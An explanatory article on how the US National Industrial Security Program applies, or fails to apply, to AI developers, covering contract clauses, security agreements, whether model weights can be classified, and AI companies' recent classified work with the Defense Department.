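# Does the National Industrial Security Program Reach AI Companies Without Classified Contracts?

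## What is the National Industrial Security Program, and what does it ask of a company?

The National Industrial Security Program (NISP) governs how private companies in the United States protect classified information that the federal government shares with them. President George H. W. Bush created it with *Executive Order 12829* (1993), which later presidents amended without changing its basic design. The program covers current, former and prospective contractors, licensees and grantees of federal agencies. Its detailed rules are in a federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020).

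### Classified information in private hands

Information becomes classified when the government determines that national security requires its protection and marks it accordingly. The three levels reflect the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: damage to national security for Confidential information, serious damage for Secret, and "exceptionally grave" damage for Top Secret. Only officials with written authority can make the initial decision to classify information, but a company's staff can carry an existing classification into new material, as when an engineer writes a report that draws on a Secret specification. Nuclear weapons information and some related data form a separate category, Restricted Data, under the Atomic Energy Act.

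Companies hold classified information because the government relies on them to build secret technology. Michael Thomas, who directs the office that oversees the program's policy, gave its advisory committee an example, recorded in the National Archives' *Transcript for the NISPPAC Public Meeting on March 18, 2026* (2026). During the Second World War, Emerson Radio, a maker of household radios, had a contract to manufacture the proximity fuse, which detonates a shell or missile near its target. Julius Rosenberg, an Army Signal Corps inspector, stole the design and passed it to the Soviet Union. Thomas traced the Soviet downing of an American U-2 spy plane in 1960 to that theft.

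Before 1993, federal agencies ran separate industrial security programs, so a company with several government customers could face several sets of rules and inspectors. The order replaced these with a single program on the grounds that "redundant, overlapping, or unnecessary requirements" harm the country's economic and technological interests. An early government pamphlet, *The National Industrial Security Program*, lists four aims: uniform procedures, mutual recognition of clearances, fewer duplicate inspections and lower costs. Companies also helped write the rules. In the foreword to the first edition of the Department of Defense's *NISP Operating Manual*, the deputy secretary of defense described close coordination with industry.

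The order requires companies to protect classified information to a standard equivalent to the government's own. The officials who write the manual must weigh the likely damage from a disclosure and the threat to the information against the short- and long-term costs of protecting it.

### Who runs the program

The National Security Council, which advises the president, gives overall policy direction. Below it, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, oversees NISP policy across the government. ISOO issues directives that bind the agencies, checks their internal rules for consistency, considers complaints from companies and reports to the president at least once a year. Its director also chairs the advisory committee, where officials and industry representatives debate policy.

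The secretary of defense is the program's executive agent, so the defense department issues the operating manual, decides which companies may have access to classified information, and inspects them. It does this work through the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which dates from 2019. GAO, Congress's audit office, reports in *Industrial Security* (2026) that DCSA serves the defense department and 35 other agencies, from the Department of Agriculture to the Federal Reserve System, and covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of US classified contracts.

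Some agencies keep authority over their own kinds of secrets. The Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission control access to information under the Atomic Energy Act, and the Director of National Intelligence does the same for intelligence sources and methods. The Department of Homeland Security runs a program for sharing classified information with the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. Each can inspect companies itself or arrange for the defense department to do so. The Federal Register's *National Industrial Security Program* (2018), a revision of ISOO's directive, formally added the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security to the list of agencies with security responsibility under the program. In practice, though, most companies deal with DCSA as their overseer.

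### What a cleared company must do

A company enters the program when the government grants it a facility clearance, a finding that it may have access to classified information. The regulations call this an entity eligibility determination. The company also signs a security agreement, usually DD Form 441, promising to follow the operating manual. A cleared company's duties under the eCFR text of the manual begin with the people who run it.

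**Senior managers and security officers.** The company must fill three main posts. The senior management official has ultimate authority over the facility and cannot delegate accountability for it. The facility security officer directs daily security measures, and a third official runs the insider threat program. One employee can hold more than one post. All must normally be US citizens, and all need personal clearances at the same level as the company's. Other owners and executives with influence over the business must either obtain clearances or accept formal exclusion from classified information, and the governing board must record any exclusion in a resolution. The company must also appoint a security manager for any computer system on its premises that processes classified information.

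Ordinary employees need clearances only if their work requires them. An employee may see a classified document only if the government has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement and they need to know what is in it. Companies must keep clearance requests to the minimum needed for the work and may not build up a reserve of cleared staff.

**Foreign control.** A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest has power over its management or operations that could lead to unauthorized access to classified information or harm the performance of a classified contract. Every applicant fills in a form, the SF 328, about its foreign ties. If DCSA finds FOCI, the company cannot obtain a clearance until it has put acceptable safeguards in place. For foreign shareholders, these depend on how much power the holding carries:

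- If the foreign investor has no right to a board seat, a board resolution may be enough. In it the board identifies the investor and certifies that the company can keep classified information out of the investor's reach.
- If the investor has a right to a board seat but no effective control, a security control agreement places at least one cleared US citizen on the board as an outside director.
- If the investor does control the company, a special security agreement lets it keep a voice on the board but denies it a majority. Access to the most sensitive categories, such as Top Secret information, may then depend on a separate finding that it serves the national interest.
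- Under a voting trust or proxy agreement, the foreign owner hands its votes to cleared US citizens and becomes little more than a beneficiary. The company can then compete for any classified contract.

Foreign influence can also come through debt or sales, in which case DCSA may ask the company to change a loan agreement, for example, or reduce its income from abroad. A cleared company negotiating a merger with a foreign buyer, or a sale to one, must notify DCSA when the talks start and submit a plan for dealing with the foreign control that would result.

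The company must run an insider threat program that gathers, combines and reports signs that an insider might do harm, knowingly or not. The manual defines an insider as a cleared member of the company's staff with authorized access to government or company resources. The relevant records can come from personnel files and network monitoring as well as from the security office.

Cleared companies must report suspected espionage, sabotage or terrorism to the FBI in writing, with a copy to DCSA. They must also report suspicious contacts, changes of ownership, and adverse information about cleared employees to DCSA. Rumor is not grounds for a report, and the manual cites court decisions that shield employers from defamation suits over required reports. When classified information may have leaked, the company must start an inquiry immediately. If the inquiry confirms a loss, a compromise or a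 suspected compromise, the company must promptly send an initial report, and later a final one that names those primarily responsible and describes what it did to prevent a repeat. Companies with classified defense contracts must also immediately report cyber incidents on their classified systems.

Employees receive a briefing before they first see classified information and insider threat training every year after that. Those who mark new documents with existing classifications need refresher training at least every two years, or they lose the authority to do so.

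**Safeguarding.** A company with a facility clearance needs separate approval from DCSA before it can keep classified material on its premises. The company then stores the material in government-approved containers, vaults or specially built rooms, and staff check at the end of each working day that everything is locked away. It also needs a system to deter and detect people carrying classified material in or out without permission, which may include random inspections at the doors. Alarm systems need DCSA's approval before installation, and classified computer systems need government authorization before use.

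DCSA regularly reviews security at cleared companies. According to GAO, Defense Department guidance sets a baseline of 12 months between reviews for facilities that may hold classified material or that operate under FOCI measures, and 18 months for the rest, although DCSA can adjust the interval according to risk. Reviewers usually give notice but can arrive without it, and they may examine any area or container under the company's control. The company also inspects itself at least once a year, and its senior management official certifies the result in writing.

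If a company fails to meet the program's requirements, DCSA may first invalidate its clearance, which bars it from new classified contracts while it fixes the problem. If the company cannot or will not protect classified information, DCSA can revoke the clearance, and the company must give up its classified material.

### The size of the program

DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and about 5,500 classified computer systems. A facility is a site, such as a plant, laboratory or office, so one company may have several. Agency officials say about 8,000 facilities keep no classified material, because their employees see it at government sites or other contractors' premises.

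According to GAO, DCSA completed 4,634 security reviews in fiscal year 2025 and documented 815 security violations that were open at some point in the year. A violation is a failure to follow the manual that could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of classified information. The typical case was a data spill, in which classified information turns up on an unclassified system. Companies reported most violations themselves, so the count depends on what they notice and disclose, and it would be a poor measure of how much foreign spies obtain.

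DCSA spent $163.2 million on this work that year and assigned 479 people to it, 329 of them in the field, or about one field employee for every 38 facilities. GAO found gaps in how the agency manages the resulting risks. By comparison, DCSA has been spending $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion a year on vetting individuals.

### Why the question arises for AI

An AI developer's most valuable asset may be its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the research and computing that produced it. In a 2024 report for the research organization RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues examined how developers could protect the weights of the most advanced models. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and defined five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security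 company whose chief executive co-authored the report. They considered attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced nation-state operations. RAND later extended the approach to algorithmic insights, which are harder to protect because they are spread more widely through an organization.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of AI companies' internal models, puts the leading developers at about level 3 on that scale. Security at that level should disrupt criminal groups and malicious insiders, but it is too weak against the attacks a nation-state could mount.

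Some writers conclude that commercial security is not enough. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) argued that Chinese intelligence services are "very likely" targeting American AI labs. Arnold cited China's record of stealing technology, an indictment over an alleged plot to steal AI secrets from Google, and a report by the firm Gladstone AI that described serious weaknesses at the labs. This is good evidence of motive and opportunity, but it does not establish that anyone has taken a leading model's weights. Arnold would leave low-risk models alone. For the riskiest, Arnold's proposals include government-audited data centers, clearances and continuing security training for staff, and a new classification system that treats models and the methods of building them as state secrets. Supporters of lighter regulation reply that the companies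 already have strong reasons of their own to behave responsibly.

The federal government has since adopted part of the aim. An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", as quoted in Lawfare.

Much of what Arnold wants for high-risk models, such as vetted staff and government inspection, is already routine for cleared companies. But the NISP exists to protect classified information, and an AI developer may have model weights that a foreign state would want, yet hold no classified information. Can the program bind such a company? If not, another legal tie to the government, such as a contract, license, grant or other agreement, might impose similar requirements for vetting, inspection, incident reporting and limits on foreign control. The company might also ask to join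 voluntarily, which raises the questions of whether the government could admit it and whether joining would make its weights safer.

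## What makes the program's duties binding on a company?

The NISP binds a company mainly by agreement. The president's order instructs federal agencies, the agencies put security terms into their contracts, and the company signs a separate agreement to follow the operating manual. A company with no such contract or agreement has no duties under the program, however sensitive its technology.

### What the order requires, and of whom

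Section 101 of the order extends the program to "current, prospective, or former contractors, licensees, or grantees". On its own, "prospective" could cover almost any American company, since almost any might sell something to the government one day. An AI developer that sells chatbot subscriptions to a civilian agency is already a current contractor in the ordinary sense.

That status has no consequences under the order unless it involves classified information. In the National Archives text, the secretary of defense's inspection role covers contractors, licensees and grantees who need or will need access to classified information, or who store or will store it. On this reading, a prospective contractor is a bidder who has to read a Secret specification to prepare an offer, and a former contractor is a company that still has the papers after the work ends. Section 201(b) fits this reading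 because it applies the manual to the release of classified information at every stage of a contract, from bidding and negotiation to termination, and throughout the licensing and grant processes. The program can therefore reach a company before it wins any work, but only if the government intends to show it classified information.

Most of the order's requirements apply to government officials. Each agency that enters into classified contracts, licenses or grants must appoint a senior official to run its part of the program, and its internal rules must be consistent with the manual. The secretary of defense must amend the government's purchasing rules to match. Under section 203(f), new contracts, licenses and grants that involve access to classified information must comply with the NISP, and agencies must amend older ones where that is feasible, economical and lawful. If someone violates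 the order or the manual, the agency head must take corrective action. The order sets no penalties for companies.

Section 203(f) also allows officials to inspect or monitor a company directly only under "the terms of a contract, license, grant, or regulation", and a similar condition applies to ISOO's own site visits. To inspect an AI lab, officials would therefore need some authority besides the order. That authority need not always be a contract, because an agency that Congress has empowered to regulate an industry could inspect under its own regulations. But the order does not create such a power, and a president's ability to impose duties on private companies without Congress is limited.

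### Who counts as a contractor

The Information Security Oversight Office's *32 CFR Part 2004 National Industrial Security Directive* (2018), which sets rules for the agencies, defines "contracts or agreements" as any type of arrangement between an agency and an outside organization, including licenses, certificates and memoranda of understanding. A research partnership could therefore bring a company into the program as easily as a weapons contract could, provided that the company needs classified information to take part.

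The directive also defines an "entity" as the particular organization to which an agency might release classified information, which can be a parent company, a subsidiary, a branch or a single site. DCSA processes a parent and its subsidiary separately. If the subsidiary will do all the classified work, DCSA may exclude the parent from access and leave it without a clearance.

The operating manual uses narrower terms, applying to nongovernment organizations that an agency has granted access to classified information. It defines a contractor as an organization that already has a facility clearance, including any licensee, grantee or certificate holder that has one. A software supplier without a clearance is not a contractor under the manual, even if it has hundreds of federal customers.

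The manual defines a "classified contract" as any contract, license, agreement or grant that a company cannot perform without access to classified information. The U.S. Army's *FAR Clause*, a guidance page, quotes a similar definition from the purchasing rules and adds that the contract document itself need not be classified. So an ordinary purchase order is a classified contract if the supplier's engineers have to read Secret drawings to fill it. Even a very sensitive product can be ordered without a classified contract if nobody at the supplier needs classified information to make it.

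### The contract clause

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rules, supplies standard clauses for federal contracts. The clause *52.204-2 Security Requirements* (2021) makes the NISP's requirements part of a contract. It applies "to the extent that this contract involves access" to Confidential, Secret or Top Secret information. Where it applies, the company must comply with its security agreement, including the operating manual, and with any revision of the manual once the company has been notified of it.

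The words "to the extent" matter because the clause appears in more contracts than it affects. Under the current drafting instructions, *FAR Overhaul*, contracting officers insert the clause when a contract "may require" access to classified information. A company could therefore have the clause in its contract but owe nothing under it if the classified part of the work never went ahead.

The clause's number is changing because the government is rewriting the whole FAR. The official FAR still listed the clause as 52.204-2 in March 2026, but the rewritten text numbers it 52.240-92. While the formal rulemaking continues, agencies use the new text through "class deviations", which are instructions to depart from the codified rules. *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a July memo from the head of contracting policy at the Department of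 War (the Department of Defense's newer name), requires contracting officers to use the rewritten Part 40 instead of the codified one. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would make the rewrite permanent and rename the clause 52.240-4, "Classified information".

The substance has barely moved. The Department of Energy's *Part 40* (2026) contains the full text of 52.240-92, and its opening paragraphs are almost identical to those of the older clause. Three later provisions affect how far the duties spread:

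- If the government changes the classification or security requirements after signing and this affects the company's costs, the contract is open to an equitable adjustment, usually a change in price.
- The company must put equivalent terms into every subcontract that involves access to classified information. It has no such duty for its other subcontracts.
- A university doing research under a cost contract has a way out if the government classifies its project or raises the classification. It must first make reasonable efforts to continue. If it cannot, and 15 days after it gives notice the two sides have found no solution, it may ask the government to end the contract in whole or in part, and the government must do so. Until the problem is resolved, it has to keep protecting the classified material.

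The clause proposed by the FAR Council would explicitly apply to purchases of commercial products, commercial services and off-the-shelf items, and to subcontracts for them. An AI developer would therefore not be exempt because it sells the government the same product it sells everyone else. At present, many FAR instructions leave contracting officers to decide whether a clause belongs in a commercial purchase. The proposal would not affect a sale in which the developer's staff never need classified information.

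An agency can also write the clause more broadly. USAID, the foreign aid agency, changed the clause's first paragraph in its *Security Requirements* (1999) because it gave some "Sensitive But Unclassified" information the same safeguards as Confidential information. A contract can thus extend such protections beyond classified material, although the company still has to accept the contract.

### The form that identifies the secrets

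The clause makes the manual apply, but DD Form 254, the Contract Security Classification Specification, identifies the classified information in a particular job. Contracting officers must review every proposed solicitation to see whether bidders or the eventual contractor may need access to classified information. If access is required, the Defense Department and the other agencies that rely on it for industrial security must use the form. An older FAR section, *53.204-1 Safeguarding classified information within industry*, pairs Form 254 with DD Form 441, the security agreement.

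Under ISOO's directive, the specification should identify the classified elements of each phase of the work, their classification level, and where the company will use or store them. It should also list any special categories of access, the classification guides the company needs, what the company may disclose about the contract, and which officials can answer questions. The agency revises the specification as the work changes.

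Only the customer agency can provide this guidance. A company that thinks a classification is wrong can challenge it, and DCSA must help the company get an answer. When the work ends, the agency tells the company how to return or dispose of the classified material. The agency may let the company keep some of it for a particular purpose, but must do so in writing.

A company with five classified contracts may have a single DD Form 441 covering its whole security program, but it needs a classification specification for each contract.

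### The security agreement

A company consents to the program's duties by signing DD Form 441, which the Department of Defense (2025) called "legally binding" in a September filing to renew approval for the form. Signing is voluntary, but DCSA cannot issue a facility clearance without it. The signature does not guarantee a clearance or a contract. The department estimated that 3,291 contractors would complete the form each year and that another 1,132 would complete a shorter form that extends the agreement to branch offices.

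The two-page agreement issued in March 2020 (Department of Defense, 2020) is between the company and the United States, acting through DCSA. According to the opening recitals, the government has bought goods or services from the company or "may in the future purchase" them, so the agreement does not depend on an existing contract. The recitals also mention preventing sabotage and "any other acts detrimental to the security of the United States". That phrase could describe the theft of an AI model, but recitals normally explain why the parties are making an agreement and do not add separate duties. The duties are in the six sections that follow.

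In Section I of the agreement, the company promises to maintain a system of security controls that meets the operating manual, which becomes part of the agreement. The government can revise the manual when it determines that national security requires it, and each revision binds the company once it has notice. The two sides can also agree to adapt the manual to the company's business.

In return, the government promises to tell the company in writing what is classified and at what level, to use the least restrictive level that gives proper protection, and to grant clearances to eligible employees who need them. The company must check that a subcontractor has a valid facility clearance before sharing classified information with it.

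Under Section II, government representatives may review, "at reasonable intervals", the procedures, methods and facilities that the company uses to comply. This gives inspectors the contractual authority that section 203(f) of the order calls for. If they find deficiencies, they must report them to the company in writing.

Under Section III, both sides must agree in writing to change the agreement itself, but the government can revise the manual on its own under Section I.

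Under Section IV, either side can end the agreement with 30 days' written notice, but its terms continue to bind a company, even a former contractor, for as long as it possesses classified information. To leave completely, the company has to return the material or dispose of it as instructed.

Under Section V, the form replaces earlier security or secrecy agreements on the same subject. It leaves in place any security terms in the company's existing supply contracts.

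Under Section VI, the government takes on no liability for the company's costs or claims under the agreement. Other contracts may cover security costs, so a defense supplier can recover some of what it spends on guards, vaults and cleared staff. A company that signed the agreement without a classified contract would have no such contract to charge.

### Does the regulation bind a company that never signed?

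There is an argument that the manual itself might bind companies, and that signing an agreement with the government only confirms duties they already have. The manual has been a federal regulation since December 2020. Before that, it was a Defense Department publication that bound companies through their agreements with the government. Regulations ordinarily bind everyone they cover, with or without their consent, and the order lists "regulation" alongside contracts, licenses and grants as a basis for inspection.

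The case against is stronger, because the manual's duties fall on contractors, which it defines as organizations with a facility clearance. The eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (2026), the manual's section on these clearances, forbids a company and its employees any access to classified information until the government has granted the company a clearance. DCSA will not grant one without a signed DD Form 441. A company that has not signed the form should therefore have neither the contractor status nor the classified information to which the duties attach.

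ISOO's directive to the agencies also relies on contracts. The manual can apply to a company "directly", which the directive explains as application through FAR clauses or other contract clauses that refer to the manual, or the contract can contain equivalent terms of its own. Even the separate arrangement for sharing secrets with operators of critical infrastructure involves a signed agreement with the Department of Homeland Security.

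A company does not take on the program's duties by receiving classified information by mistake. Suppose an official breaks the rules by emailing a Secret report to an AI company that has no clearance. The government will probably ask for the report back, but the company still has not promised to appoint a security officer or open its offices to DCSA. The email does expose the company to the criminal law on national defense information, which applies whether or not a company belongs to the program.

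### What a cleared company stands to lose

Enforcement usually starts with the written report of deficiencies. After an unfavorable review, DCSA can also notify the company's government customers and, if the company is a subcontractor, the prime contractor, which holds the main contract. Notifying the prime contractor can hurt the subcontractor's business before DCSA takes any formal action, because the prime contractor has its own security record to protect.

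A company whose clearance is invalidated cannot take on new classified work, and under the eCFR text it may continue its existing classified contracts only if the agency concerned agrees. Revocation ends its access altogether, and a company that cannot comply with the manual risks revocation even if it has not lost any classified information. DCSA can also close a clearance simply because the company no longer needs access.

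Because the FAR clause makes the manual a term of the contract, a serious security failure can also be a breach of contract. The agency can terminate the contract for default, and in severe cases the government can bar the company from federal contracting.

A company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment can also owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act, plus a penalty for each claim. Whistleblowers can bring these cases and keep a share of the recovery. A cleared company might face such a case if it billed for classified work while hiding a serious violation of the manual. But in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar*, a 2016 case about a mental health clinic, the Supreme Court required the hidden violation to be material to the government's decision to pay. A late training course would probably not meet that test, but the government would have a better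 case if a senior manager falsely certified the annual self-inspection.

The criminal statutes apply to people and companies whether or not they have signed DD Form 441. Section 793 of the federal criminal code covers national defense information, and it applies even to people who hold such material lawfully but allow its removal or loss through gross negligence. The maximum sentence is ten years. Section 798 makes it a crime to disclose classified information about codes and communications intelligence. Section 1924 applies to government officers, employees, contractors and consultants who knowingly take classified documents to keep them in an unauthorized place. Staff at a cleared company face more risk under these laws than most people because they handle the material.

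Apart from the criminal law, most of these sanctions work by threatening a company's government business, so they are severe for a shipbuilder that depends on classified contracts. An AI developer that earns nearly all its money from the public would be hurt less by losing a clearance. If it finds the manual too burdensome, it can also finish its classified work, return the material and end the agreement.

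### Two developers, one classified subcontract

Alder and Birch are hypothetical AI companies of about the same size that train similar models. The same foreign pension fund owns a small stake in each, and both sell to an aircraft maker that has a facility clearance.

The aircraft maker wants Alder to build a search tool for maintenance records, some of which are Secret, and Alder's engineers must read those records to make the tool work. Alder has no clearance, so the aircraft maker sponsors it for one. Alder signs DD Form 441, declares its foreign ties and submits its senior managers and security officers for vetting. Once DCSA has cleared the company and the engineers, the engineers read the records at the aircraft maker's plant. Alder keeps nothing classified at its own offices, so it doesn't have to pay for approved storage.

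Birch supplies the same kind of tool for the aircraft maker's catalog of spare parts, none of which is classified.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Security clause in the subcontract | Applies to the classified work | No effect, even if the text is there |
| DD Form 254 | Identifies the Secret records and where engineers may use them | None |
| DD Form 441 | Signed before DCSA grants the clearance | None |
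| Vetting | Senior managers, security officers and the engineers on the project | Birch's own hiring checks |
| Foreign ownership | Declares the pension fund's stake to DCSA and reports relevant changes | No declaration under the NISP |
| Inspection | Regular DCSA reviews and an annual self-inspection | No DCSA reviews |
| Reporting | Suspicious contacts, adverse information about cleared staff, and any loss of classified information | No reports under the NISP |
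| Sanctions | Loss of the clearance and of classified work, plus ordinary contract remedies | Ordinary contract remedies |

Birch may still owe some basic cybersecurity duties under other clauses in its contract, but these are not part of the NISP. A foreign intelligence service might well prefer Birch's model weights to the maintenance records that Alder's engineers read, but this doesn't affect Birch's duties under the program.

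If the aircraft maker asked Birch to add the Secret records to its tool, the aircraft maker would need to put the security clause and a DD Form 254 into the subcontract, and Birch would need a clearance before its engineers saw any of the records.

Alder can leave the program when its project ends. It makes sure that its engineers have kept no classified notes, asks DCSA to close its clearance and gives 30 days' notice under the security agreement. After that, it has no more duties under the NISP than Birch does, although its engineers must still protect the classified information they learned.

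## Does a classified contract bring a lab's commercial model weights under the program?

A classified contract does not by itself bring a lab's commercial model weights under the program. Alder, the hypothetical developer whose engineers read Secret maintenance records, has to protect those records, but its clearance does not make its commercial model weights classified. Alder could follow every rule in the operating manual and still keep the weights on ordinary commercial servers.

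### What the government can classify

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets four conditions for classifying information for the first time. All four must hold:

- An official with the authority to classify information makes the decision.
- The US government owns the information, controls it or produced it, or someone else produced it for the government.
- It falls within one of the order's listed categories, such as weapons systems, intelligence activities, or scientific and technological matters relating to national security.
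- The official determines that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

An advanced AI model could plausibly meet the conditions on subject matter and damage, for example if its weights would help a foreign military break into American computer systems. The condition about ownership and control is the obstacle, because a private lab paid for the model, trained it and decides who may use it.

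"Control" here means only the authority of the agency that originated the information, or its successor, to regulate access to it. Being a lab's largest customer therefore does not give an agency control of the lab's weights.

Whether a lab produced a model "for" the government depends more on the contract. If the Defense Department pays a lab to train a model to its specification, the weights probably meet the condition, even if the lab keeps some rights in them. If the department buys subscriptions to an existing model, the weights do not meet it.

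In July 2025 the defense department awarded an agreement worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed after a dispute between the two, the company was to identify uses for its technology and eventually design a prototype AI service specifically for the department. The department could argue that Anthropic was producing the prototype for the government, but that argument would be much weaker for the underlying general-purpose model, which Anthropic built for all its customers.

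The operating manual takes a similar approach to information that a cleared company develops outside its classified contracts. The company can ask an agency to decide whether the information needs classification. But the information is eligible only if it incorporates classified information that the company has received, or if the government has acquired an interest in it. A lab that wanted the government to classify its commercial weights could not bring this about simply by asking. The government would first have to buy an interest in them, for example. (Restricted Data follows different rules under the Atomic Energy Act.)

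### Three sets of weights in one lab

Suppose Alder stays in the program and wins a larger contract. The Defense Department wants Alder's commercial model on a Secret network, and later wants a version trained on Secret intelligence reports. Alder's technology now exists in three forms: the original commercial model, the copy on the Secret network, and the version trained on Secret reports.

Alder trained its commercial model with its investors' money and sells access to the public. The new contract does not change who produced or controls the weights, so they remain unclassified. The NISP does not restrict where Alder stores them.

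The copy on the Secret network contains the same numbers as the original. Installing it there doesn't make the original classified, just as installing a spreadsheet program on a classified computer doesn't make every other copy of the program classified. But Alder's engineers can't just carry a drive from the Secret network back to the office, because a drive that has been in a classified system normally counts as classified until someone with the right authority clears it for release.

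Users will also create classified material while using the model, such as prompts, answers and saved files. None of this enters the weights unless someone trains the model on it. In Anthropic's case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as undisputed that Anthropic only provides the model to the department or to a main defense contractor. Once the model is running, it stays fixed. Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see the department's prompts, and updating it requires replacing the whole model with a newly trained one.

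A foreign spy could therefore steal the same weights from Alder's commercial servers as from the Secret network, and the commercial servers would probably be easier to break into. Only a theft from the Secret network would clearly require Alder to report a loss or compromise of classified information to DCSA.

The version trained on intelligence reports is different because training changes the weights, and models can memorize and reproduce passages from their training data. Under Executive Order 13526, weights that can reproduce a Secret report would probably also be classified Secret, because they contain the same information in a new form.

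The answer is less clear if Alder trains on a few Secret documents among billions of ordinary ones and no test can recover them from the model. The order does not mention model weights, so the answer would have to come from the contract's DD Form 254 and the customer's classification guides. A cautious official would probably treat the weights as Secret, since proving that a model has retained nothing is very hard. Alder could reduce the problem by putting the new training into an adapter, a small add-on file loaded on top of the commercial model. Only the adapter would then be Secret.

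Alder also has to keep classified information from reaching its commercial side. If it used the special version's answers to train its next commercial model, it could release Secret information to millions of customers. The simplest safeguard is to let models move only from the commercial side to the classified side.

A model built for classified work isn't necessarily classified. Anthropic described a version of Claude that it had fine-tuned, or trained further, for use on classified networks. It built its "Claude Gov" models using feedback from national security agencies, partly to improve their handling of classified documents, but that doesn't mean it trained them on such documents. In August 2025, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, announced an agreement to supply Claude Gov to the executive branch, Congress and the courts.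 They probably would not have offered it so widely if its weights were classified.

### Duties that cover the company and duties that follow the secrets

Many of a cleared company's duties apply only where there is classified material. These include approved storage, computer system authorization, markings, need-to-know checks, and loss reports. None of them protects Alder's commercial weights.

Other duties apply to the company as an organization. It must declare and limit foreign control, obtain clearances for its senior managers, run an insider threat program and report suspicious contacts. These duties can make commercial weights somewhat safer as a side effect.

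The rules on foreign control probably do the most to protect the commercial weights. If a foreign state-owned fund bought a controlling stake in Alder, safeguards such as a proxy agreement would make it much harder for the fund to order Alder's managers to hand over anything, including those weights. If a foreign investor had only a small stake and no right to a board seat, the board's promise to keep classified information away from that investor would not stop Alder from giving it a copy of the commercial model, although export controls might.

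The program's vetting can miss the people who have access to Alder's commercial model weights. Alder's chief executive needs a clearance, but the engineers who run its training cluster need one only if they also need classified information. Alder can't request clearances that its classified work doesn't require. An engineer who can copy the entire commercial model may therefore have passed only Alder's own hiring checks, while a colleague who reads maintenance records has been through a federal background investigation.

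The insider threat program has a similar gap. It covers only cleared staff, and under the manual, harm to a company's own information counts only to the extent that it affects the company's obligations to protect classified information. Alder could use the same team and monitoring tools to watch for theft of its weights, which would be sensible and cheaper than building a second program, but the manual does not require it.

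The program's reporting rules may do more to protect commercial weights. A cleared company must tell the FBI about possible espionage at any of its locations, even if no classified material is involved. If Alder found signs that a foreign intelligence service was copying its commercial weights, it would be hard to justify not reporting them. Alder must also report attempts to recruit or exploit its cleared employees, whatever the recruiter seems to want. An approach to an uncleared researcher is less certain to be reported. In either case, someone has to notice the problem first, which depends on Alder's own security.

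Alder can also reduce how much of its business these duties cover by creating a subsidiary for government work and asking DCSA to exclude the parent company from classified information. The subsidiary would have the cleared managers, the insider threat program and the inspections, while the parent would keep the commercial weights. DCSA would still examine the parent's foreign ownership, because whoever controls the parent may control the subsidiary, but most of the other side effects would be limited to the subsidiary.

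### Which AI developers do classified work

At least four leading American developers have agreed to supply models for classified use: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Clear public evidence of a facility clearance exists only for Anthropic.

DCSA granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Even so, Anthropic's models reached classified systems through other companies' platforms. U.S. defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the defense department has used Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners since March 2025. One of those partners is the software company Palantir, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026).

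OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified environments in February 2026. The company said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the models would run only in the cloud, that it would operate and update the safety filters itself, that cleared OpenAI engineers would help the government, and that cleared safety researchers would also be involved. Since employees normally get their clearances through a cleared employer, OpenAI probably has its own facility clearance. But its statement does not identify who holds the clearance for the sites where the models run, which could be a cloud company.

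On May 1, 2026, the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover cloud environments for Secret data and for more sensitive material, including Top Secret data. DefenseScoop noted that it was unclear whether all eight already had full authorization to operate there. Such authorization would not show whether a company has a facility clearance, because it applies to a computing environment rather than to the company itself. Chiacu (2026) of Reuters relayed a report that Google's agreement allows "any lawful government purpose", but that wording does not show whether Google has a clearance either.

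A parent company's government business is weak evidence about whether its AI unit is cleared. SpaceX, for example, launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the National Security Space Launch program in 2025 and absorbed xAI in February 2026, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). A company that launches spy satellites almost certainly has cleared facilities, but that does not establish that the same clearance covers the former xAI's people and buildings.

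A lab may not need a clearance if a cleared cloud company receives the weights, installs them and handles all the classified data, because the lab's own staff may never see any of it. The military could then depend on the model every day while the lab stayed outside the NISP, without DCSA inspections or a declaration of its foreign investors. OpenAI's engineers work with the government directly, so it is less likely to stay outside the program than a developer that only hands over a finished model.

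### When the government ends the relationship

A company that does classified work stays in the program only as long as the government wants that work. In early 2026 the defense department demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on March 3 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. Two days later the department told its components to remove Anthropic's products from their systems within 180 days. In June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models (Fortune, 2026).

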